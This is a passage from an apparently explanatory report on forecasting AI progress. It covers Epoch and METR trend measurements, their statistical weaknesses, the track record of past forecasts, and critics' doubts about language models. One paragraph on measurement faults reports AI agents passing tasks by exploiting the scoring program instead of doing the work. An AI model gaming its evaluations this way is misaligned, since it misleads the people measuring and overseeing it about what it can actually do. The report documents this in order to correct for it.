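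Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the scores of models that set a record on release. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the record has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason before answering. GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, kept pace with the scaling laws but scored only 137.6 in February 2025, two months after the reasoning model o1 had reached 142.7. The rise since 2024 is therefore largely due to a new method that the earlier trend did not include. Extending the recent trend assumes either that this method will keep producing gains or that another will replace it.

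Short-term trends in the index can be misleading. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later the best new model, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5. Someone extending that year's trend would have predicted stagnation, but by June 2026 the record was 162.5. Epoch's trend line ends there. Extending it to 3 September 2026 gives 165.3, with a 90 percent chance that the next record would fall between 162.0 and 170.8. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra that day, and Epoch gave it a score of 167. Extending the line to the start of 2027 gives about 170, with a range from 166 to 176.

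The companies' own figures suggest faster growth. OpenAI measures a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled draws on that company's own version. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8; The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). The case for acceleration therefore rests largely on unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

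### METR's time horizon

METR introduced a more intuitive measure, the 50 percent time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that a model completes successfully 50 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measurement method.

METR first pays professionals, who have about five years' relevant experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. Then an AI agent, which is a model with software tools that let it act over many steps, attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the 50 percent horizon, the chance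 of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80 percent.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can run by itself. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. An agent with a two-hour horizon also does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR examined its results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

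*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) gives rounded figures for the length of tasks that successive models could complete. GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, managed 30-second tasks. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 12 hours in February 2026. METR's highest estimate on that set of tasks is at least 16 hours, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that it tested in March 2026. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimate for that model was about 3.1 hours.

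Armed forces often need much higher reliability than that. If the curve through those two points also held at higher reliability levels, the 99 percent horizon would be about four minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent figure, because measuring one would require many more short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### One dataset, several doubling times

If horizons grow exponentially, plotting their logarithms against release date gives a straight line, whose slope determines the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days based on models released since 2019, 131 days based on those since 2023, and 89 days based on those since 2024. At these rates, the horizon would grow in a year by factors of about 3.6, 7 and 17, respectively.

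Growth has sped up, so a line fitted only to recent models is steeper and gives a shorter doubling time. The longer series has more data and depends less on any one model. But reasoning models changed how developers train AI, so results from 2019 may be a poor guide to the present rate. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the recent pace will ease in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. Developers can expand reinforcement learning very fast only while it is a small part of their compute budget.

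Some of the recent rapid growth may also come from measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed this easy stretch between the releases of GPT-4 and o1, so it may exaggerate growth in 2023 and 2024, but it cannot explain the growth since then.

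So far, forecasters who used the slower rate have been too cautious. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, calculated that the long-run trend would give a horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) that METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had already made her forecast look much too conservative.

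### From two working days to a working year

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the 50 percent horizon will reach 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year. It was 16 hours in March 2026, so it has to grow by a factor of 125, or about seven doublings. The 80 percent horizon of 3.1 hours would have to grow by a factor of about 645, or 9.3 doublings, to reach the same length. The table also includes a doubling time of four months, the figure in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

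| Doubling time | 2,000 hours at 50% success | 2,000 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 1.7 years: November 2027 | 2.3 years: June 2028 |
| Four months | 2.3 years: July 2028 | 3.1 years: April 2029 |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 2.5 years: September 2028 | 3.3 years: July 2029 |
| 196 days (models since 2019) | 3.7 years: December 2029 | 5.0 years: March 2031 |

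Changing the start date of the trend shifts the projected date by two years at 50 percent success and by almost three at 80 percent. Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 percent delays the projected date by seven to fifteen months. But even the latest date in the table is earlier than many forecasts for human-level AI in the expert surveys.

The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant. If the first doubling took four months and each one after it took 10 percent less time than the last, seven doublings would take 1.7 years instead of 2.3. If each took 10 percent longer, they would take 3.2 years. METR prefers a constant doubling time because, in its 2025 data, an exponential curve fitted better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity. It also considered an S-shaped curve, which looks just like an exponential at first and then levels off. Because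 of that similarity, small differences in the early data can lead to very different estimates of where the curve levels off. METR had seen no sign of slowing, but the data could not show whether growth would level off later, or where.

### How much capability is enough?

A working year is an arbitrary target. To predict when AI will reach a particular milestone, a forecaster also has to decide what level of capability the milestone requires, which can't be read from the trend. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he requires for an automated coder from three years to one, a reduction of about 1.6 doublings. With a constant doubling time of four months, this change would move the forecast date about six months earlier without any improvement in the models.

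Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* criticised readers who took METR's original study to mean that AGI would arrive within five years. The article argued that the study provided little evidence about AGI, beyond some evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. That evidence is weaker now because the trend has since sped up, but the main objection, that writing software is only one part of most jobs AGI would have to do, still applies.

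An earlier forecast depended even more on the required level. In 2020 Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers would be able to afford to train transformative AI. She projected the price of compute, spending on the largest training runs and improvements in training methods. She used the human brain as a guide to how much compute such a system would need. Her estimates ranged from about 10^24 operations, the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood, to about 10^41, the computation performed by all our ancestors' nervous systems during evolution. She spread her probability over these and several intermediate estimates, and her median date was about 2050.

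The two comparisons differ by a factor of 10^17, so the choice of weights mattered far more than small errors in the price of chips. Such a wide range also leaves room for other influences. A reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* suggested, without being sure, that social pressure may have affected the result. Cotra later revised her estimates in the same direction as opinion around her. She attributed the changes largely to further thought and discussion, and new arguments can be good reasons to change a forecast.

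With time horizons, forecasters no longer need to compare computers with brains, because researchers can observe AI doing the tasks. But forecasters still have to judge whether a system that can do a month-long or year-long task could run a research laboratory.

### Faults in the measurements

METR can measure a model's time horizon only if it has tasks that the model usually fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its current suite take people eight hours or more, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. METR's 12-hour estimate for that model therefore had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or about 11 months of progress at the fastest rate and almost two years at the slowest. David Rein of METR, whom Lee quotes, stressed how imprecise the estimate was. METR now warns that any estimate above 16 hours is unreliable, and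 the extrapolation starts in that range.

The human times are uncertain too. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. For some tasks, METR had no reliable times and relied on expert estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with these uncertainties included. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

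Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, rejects the measure more fundamentally. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he praises the care that went into the tasks but says that rating their difficulty by how long people take is a flawed premise. Fithian's results partly support him. Human time barely predicted difficulty for AI on tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, but it predicted difficulty well on longer tasks.

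Cheating can distort the figures even more, because an agent sometimes passes a task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR looks for such runs with software and human reviewers, then decides how to score them. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, the horizon was either about 11 hours or over 270, depending on that decision. The gap is more than four doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling.

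Benchmarks can also contain faulty questions for which correct answers are marked wrong. These make a model look worse than it is and can make progress appear to have reached a limit. Leaked questions make models look better than they are, and Sarma and colleagues report evidence of leaks across widely used benchmarks. They recommend tests with new questions every month, or private sets that developers never see. METR keeps most of its tasks unpublished to prevent leaks. It has also had to fix faulty tasks and, in March 2026, a mistake in its statistics.

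The hardest fault to correct is that METR's tasks are unusually clean. A computer can score all of them automatically. Few penalise mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource, and none involves other agents who might cooperate or compete. A military planner has to deal with all three. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores.

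METR tried to address this in its latest evaluation, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). The new tests include much longer tasks and others that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but that models did worse where success was hard to define. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

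In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam used data from AI companies to estimate the length of real research tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). His estimate was about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for unclear requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extending the benchmark trends gave lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

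Part of this gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR's testers are new to each problem, and Naam notes that an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. A task that METR times at 160 minutes could then take an expert inside a company 16 minutes. If the difference is tenfold, the benchmarks overstate performance by a factor of about three or four. At four months per doubling, that would delay the extrapolated dates by seven or eight months, provided the gap stays the same size.

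### Why the trends may still hold

Several of these faults affect the height of the trend line more than its slope. If METR timed every task at twice its true length, each model's horizon would also double, but the doubling time would be unchanged. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. One possible exception, which he could not test, is that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. The times for those tasks would then be too short compared with those for easier tasks, which could change the doubling time.

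Different measures also sped up at about the same time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in its index accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon by 40 percent in October. Both changes roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. Since then the index has risen in nearly a straight line, across models from several companies. A fault in one benchmark could not easily produce this pattern. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the group's method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth, although the horizons themselves differed greatly.

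The measures are not fully independent, because most of them use tasks with answers that a computer can check. Developers also train models on such tasks, so scores could rise together while the models' judgement improved much more slowly. Evidence from real work is therefore especially valuable, and so far it is mixed.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 percent. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. The length of task they could complete at a 23 percent success rate more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's slowest trend. Yet Naam finds that the length they could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly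 between June and October than the benchmarks would suggest, so the gap between measured and expected length was widening.

Both findings can be true if agents are getting better at long tasks while still failing many short ones for reasons unrelated to length. In October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. If staff gave them harder tasks, the figures would understate the progress.

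## How well have earlier forecasts done?

In the largest forecasting tournament on these questions so far, most participants did no better than a rule that extended current trends. Superforecasters and many specialists expected AI's scores in mathematics and programming to rise far more slowly than they did. Several heads of AI companies, however, expected AI to surpass people, or to join the workforce, sooner than it has. Forecasts of human-level AI are much harder to score because only the earliest predicted dates have passed.

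### The long record

Researchers have predicted human-level machines since the early days of computing. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation.

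In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, the oldest from 1950. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. This suggests that, for sixty years, forecasters often thought human-level AI was about a generation away.

Armstrong and Sotala's data on predictions of human-level AI support only limited conclusions. The sample consists of statements people chose to publish, so it leaves out anyone who thought human-level AI too distant or uncertain to write about. Armstrong and Sotala also had to turn vague remarks into single years. They reported that experts' predictions looked just like other people's, but Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and both agreed with her.

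Until human-level AI exists, a record of this kind can also show only that forecasts of it were too early, even if people who now expect slow progress are badly wrong. Anyone who predicted human-level AI by 1985 was wrong by 1986, but nobody can show that a forecast of 2100 is too late until it arrives.

The predicted wait for advanced AI has also changed in recent forecasts. In AI Impacts' surveys, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Sarma and colleagues report that the wait for general AI predicted on Metaculus shrank from 50 years to about five, counted from 2025. The site's users then moved their date later, and in July 2026 it was six years away, even though AI had kept improving.

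### Forecasts that were too slow

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised one of the first AI forecasting contests precise enough to score. In 2021 he had professional forecasters predict the best score AI would have achieved by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The record was then about 7 percent, and the forecasters expected it to reach about 13 percent. A Google model reached 50 percent, roughly what they had forecast for 2025. They also underestimated progress on exam questions, but overestimated it on a test of recognising images altered slightly to fool the model.

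Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear war or pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they deliberated in four stages, and the institute rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

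The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group of forecasters had assigned to what AI went on to achieve. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer.

| What AI achieved | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
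| Score on MMLU (examination questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If a group is as likely to guess too low as too high, it should give an average probability of about 50 percent to results at least as good as those that occurred. The specialists averaged 24.6 percent and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. These four misses are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because all four results depended on the same advances in language models. The Olympiad question also asked in which year AI would win gold. If AI had still not won gold in 2025, that question would have remained open and been left out of the results.

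The participants overestimated how cheap hydrogen made with renewable electricity would become, so they did not underestimate technology in general. It cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the trend rule, or even a rule that assumed nothing would change. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen, which favours such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not beat the trend rule either.

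Months of discussion did little to narrow the two groups' disagreement about the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. At the end, the median AI specialist still put the chance at about 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4 percent.

The institute's standing panel has made similar mistakes since. In late 2025 it forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

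The forecast was too low, but a reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the forecast implied about two. A score of 33 percent on a set that small has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. And because the question asks for the highest score, a poor result on later problems can't lower the answer.

The panel also forecast too little progress on METR's time horizon. In April and May 2026, it forecast the longest task that AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

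Superforecasters may also have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at their own work. Their median forecast was that AI would beat them on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill, by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute announced AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters. The superforecasters' prediction could still turn out about right, because it was about when AI would beat them rather than match them.

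A detailed model can also underestimate the pace of progress because of one wrong assumption. Cotra's 2020 model of transformative AI came close on spending and on the price of compute. But it assumed that better methods would make compute 30 percent more effective each year, when the real figure was about 200 percent, according to a retrospective that a reader quotes in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Over five years, gains of 30 percent a year multiply the effect of compute by less than 4, while gains of 200 percent a year multiply it by 243.

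### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027* contained enough numbers for Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) to grade their own scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put overall progress in 2025 at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, where 50 percent would mean that events were taking twice as long. This figure is averaged by category, because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute and would have dominated a plain average, which gives 75 percent.

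Progress at 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario is close to what Kokotajlo expected. His median for an intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028 when the scenario came out, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The scenario had AI matching the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 percent of that pace, it would take about 35 months, until March 2028.

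In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. It had also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of these was among the scenario's worst misses. It predicted that a programming score would rise from 72 to 85 percent, but the score reached only 74.5 percent. Part of the increase in the estimate may therefore come from dropping these predictions.

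The group found more errors in the scenario's political predictions. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, and leading American companies were less secure than predicted. The largest error was about how much attention the public would pay to AI. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI's acceleration of its own development was five months ahead of the scenario. If they are right, the scenario overestimated the pace of progress in 2025 but underestimated this acceleration in 2026.

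Company leaders have made bolder claims with less detail. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous tracking site AI Forecast Ledger, marks this forecast as missed. Amodei later said that it had come true inside Anthropic and at some other companies. He could make this defence because he had never specified whose code he meant. The site also gives a missed grade to Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and to Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The deadline for Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 is still a few months away.

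People who grade forecasts can disagree about the same events. *AI 2027* predicted that AI systems in 2025 would function more like employees. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged this fairly accurate, citing the rapid spread of Anthropic's coding agent, while AI Forecast Ledger counted Altman's very similar prediction as a failure.

AI Forecast Ledger has settled five forecasts, of which only one came true, but it tracks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be among the boldest. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Neither success rate is a good measure of skill, because a forecaster can score highly by predicting only safe things. Fair scoring needs a probability for each forecast, which public figures seldom give.

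*Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades three of the essay's main predictions as on track and four as open or too early to judge. The essay was clearly wrong that freely available models would fade away. This error matters to states because a lead in AI is worth less if rivals can download models that are almost as good.

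### The sceptics

In March 2022 Gary Marcus published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Scores on the MATH problems jumped three months later, and GPT-4 came out a year later, so the title was wrong as a forecast of what larger models would be able to do. Marcus had also argued that such models would remain unreliable, and that claim has held up better. His predictions for 2024 were more specific. He correctly expected several models at about the level of GPT-4, no GPT-5, price wars and no robust fix for models making up facts. He also expected no major advance that year, but the release of reasoning models in the autumn counts against that prediction.

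In January 2022, Yann LeCun said that no model trained on text alone, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models were correctly answering questions about such situations. LeCun can still argue that they lack a proper model of the physical world, but this example no longer supports that view.

### Test scores against economic effects

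Many people who follow AI think that forecasters underestimate test scores and overestimate economic effects. A survey by the website AI Digest, which asked for forecasts about 2025, is a useful check because most of its 421 respondents expected rapid progress, and half thought high-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results, and the table lists them alongside other scored forecasts.

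| Forecaster | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest | MATH, June 2022 | 13% | 50% |
| Panel experts, in Forecasting Research Institute | LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| AI Digest survey, in Epoch AI | Cybench (hacking contests), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| The same survey | OSWorld (ordinary computer use), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| The same survey | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
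| The same survey | SWE-bench Verified (repairing software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| *AI 2027*, in Lifland and Kokotajlo | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| AI Digest survey, in Epoch AI | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| *AI 2027*, in Lifland and Kokotajlo | Annualised revenue of the leading company, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
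| *AI 2027*, in Lifland and Kokotajlo | An AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| AI Digest survey, in Epoch AI | Americans who name technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% |

General forecasters and the expert panel underestimated test scores, often badly. People who expected rapid progress came much closer, and their forecasts were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Their largest error was underestimating scores on hacking, where some respondents had thought that companies would be reluctant to report high scores. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high" during 2025, which it did. These two underestimates may matter more to governments than all the mathematics scores.

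The belief about economic effects does not hold for revenue. Even a group this confident about AI underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half. An out-of-date starting figure explains some of the error, but many respondents had also assumed that combined revenue would double or triple in the year, when it grew about 4.8-fold.

Forecasts about AI's effect on work have more often overestimated the pace of change. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger lists that forecast as missed. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers expected AI tools to cut the time their tasks took by 24 percent, but the tools made the tasks take 19 percent longer. A later METR study, which the AI Futures Project cites, found that AI made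 programmers 4 to 20 percent faster. METR thinks that range is too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part.

Customers have paid for AI sooner than forecasters expected, but AI has replaced workers later than some prominent people predicted. There is fairly good evidence that forecasters underestimated AI's test scores, though several of the results involve the same few tests and the same rapid improvement in language models. The evidence on work is weak because it consists mostly of famous remarks, and people remember the ones that turned out wrong.

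### Why one good year proves little

People's accuracy over a year or two has so far been little help in deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on risks over the century. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and those who expected it later were about equally accurate. Cotra came third out of 421 in that survey, but her time-horizon forecast for the following year soon looked too cautious.

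People with very different views about when advanced AI will arrive can expect nearly the same benchmark scores next year. Lifland expects it soon, while Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away. Epoch AI notes that the two differ mainly over how much benchmark scores indicate about progress towards advanced AI, so both could predict next year's scores correctly.

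If a forecaster who expects fast progress gives some result next year a 60 percent chance, one who expects slow progress gives it 50 percent, and it happens, an observer who had thought both views equally likely should now give the fast view about a 55 percent chance of being right. Reaching 90 percent would take about twelve such results, all independent and favoring the fast view. AI produces few independent results, because one new method can raise scores on every test at once. There are also no earlier cases of human-level AI to show how high scores relate to its arrival.

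One of the tournament's questions comes closer to the real dispute. It is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and specialists 9 percent. If he has, the result will favour the specialists, who gave that outcome nine times the probability, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters only slightly, because they gave that outcome 99 percent and the specialists gave it 91.

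## Why do some researchers doubt that present methods can get there?

Most researchers who doubt present methods still expect AI's test scores to rise, but they argue that today's systems lack something human-level work requires. Depending on the critic, the missing element is an understanding of the physical world, the ability to learn a new task from little experience, reliability on unfamiliar problems, lasting memory of lessons learned on the job, or the originality to invent new methods. Mathematical results from 2026 have badly weakened the objection about originality. The objections about the physical world and learning on the job have held up better.

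In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey in its *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. Of the 475 respondents, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. According to AEI's *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025), a RAND report from the same period raised similar doubts because language models made mistakes with great confidence and had trouble with simple problems that had been reworded. RAND's researchers advised the United States to invest in other approaches too, such as brain-inspired computing, instead of relying on language models alone in its race with China.

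The AAAI result is now dated. Four months after its publication, the best model could solve only about 5 percent of a set of research-level mathematics problems that AI has since finished solving. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 52 percent of researchers thought that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, but the question and the respondents were different, so the two figures don't show a trend.

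### Learning about the world from text

Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun regards large language models as a dead end. LeCun's doubts led him to leave Meta and found a company, AMI Labs. He argues that an intelligent agent has to predict what its actions will do. People learn to do this mostly by watching and handling things, and written language records only a narrow, abstract part of what they learn. He concludes that a system trained on text alone will lack a sound sense of cause, space and physical law, however much text it processes.

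He supports this with a calculation described in IT之家's Chinese news report *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a word. That is nearly all the public text on the internet, and it amounts to at most 90 terabytes at three bytes per token. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun estimates that the optic nerve carries 2 megabytes per second, so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes through the eyes alone.

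LeCun's calculation counts bytes, which are a poor measure of how much anyone can learn from data. One second of vision looks much like the next, and children who are blind from birth learn to reason without any visual data. His conclusion also applies only to text, while the leading models already train on images and sound. A developer could accept his whole argument and respond by adding more video to the training data.

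LeCun's alternative is a world model, a system that predicts how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. AMI Labs is building one that predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every detail. In October 2026 he told a conference in Seoul that language models still do not reliably understand physical laws or foresee the consequences of actions, according to Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*.

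He repeated the point on 22 November, after Elon Musk had greeted a mathematical proof as the arrival of superintelligence. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes his answer that AI still cannot drive a car in all places and conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in 20 hours of practice, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do untrained. Other users replied that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers.

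The replies show that machines can do a good deal of driving, but they don't explain why machines need so much more practice than people do. Whether that matters depends on what is being forecast. A system that can't drive or fold laundry wouldn't meet the AI Impacts survey's definition of high-level machine intelligence, which includes physical work. But it could still meet a definition of AGI that covers only cognitive work, and could still break into computer networks.

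### Whether errors compound

LeCun's other argument, from 2023, concerns the way language models write. They produce one token at a time, and each choice depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. If each step is right with probability *p* and any mistake is fatal, the chance of completing *n* steps is

P(n) = p^n

If a model gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time, and errors are independent, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or 37 percent. For 1,000 steps, it is about 0.004 percent. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) give the 100-step example in *Beyond Exponential Decay* before they criticise the argument that errors compound this way.

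The same formula can support a more optimistic view. The length of task that a system completes half the time is

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

This gives 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 percent. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely change the score on most benchmarks, makes the tasks a model can finish ten times as long. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) conclude that tests of short tasks can make progress seem to slow while the length of task a model can finish grows exponentially.

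The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant from step to step and that the system never repairs a mistake. Suppose the system makes an error on 1 percent of steps but corrects nine out of ten errors before they do harm. Only 0.1 percent of steps then leave an uncorrected error, and the length again grows from 69 steps to 693. Programmers get the same benefit by testing their code as they write it.

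Sinha and colleagues also tested the assumption that accuracy stays constant from step to step. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model only had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet the best model, which had 32 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths), fell below 50 percent accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. At a constant 99 percent accuracy per turn, that drop would have taken 69 turns.

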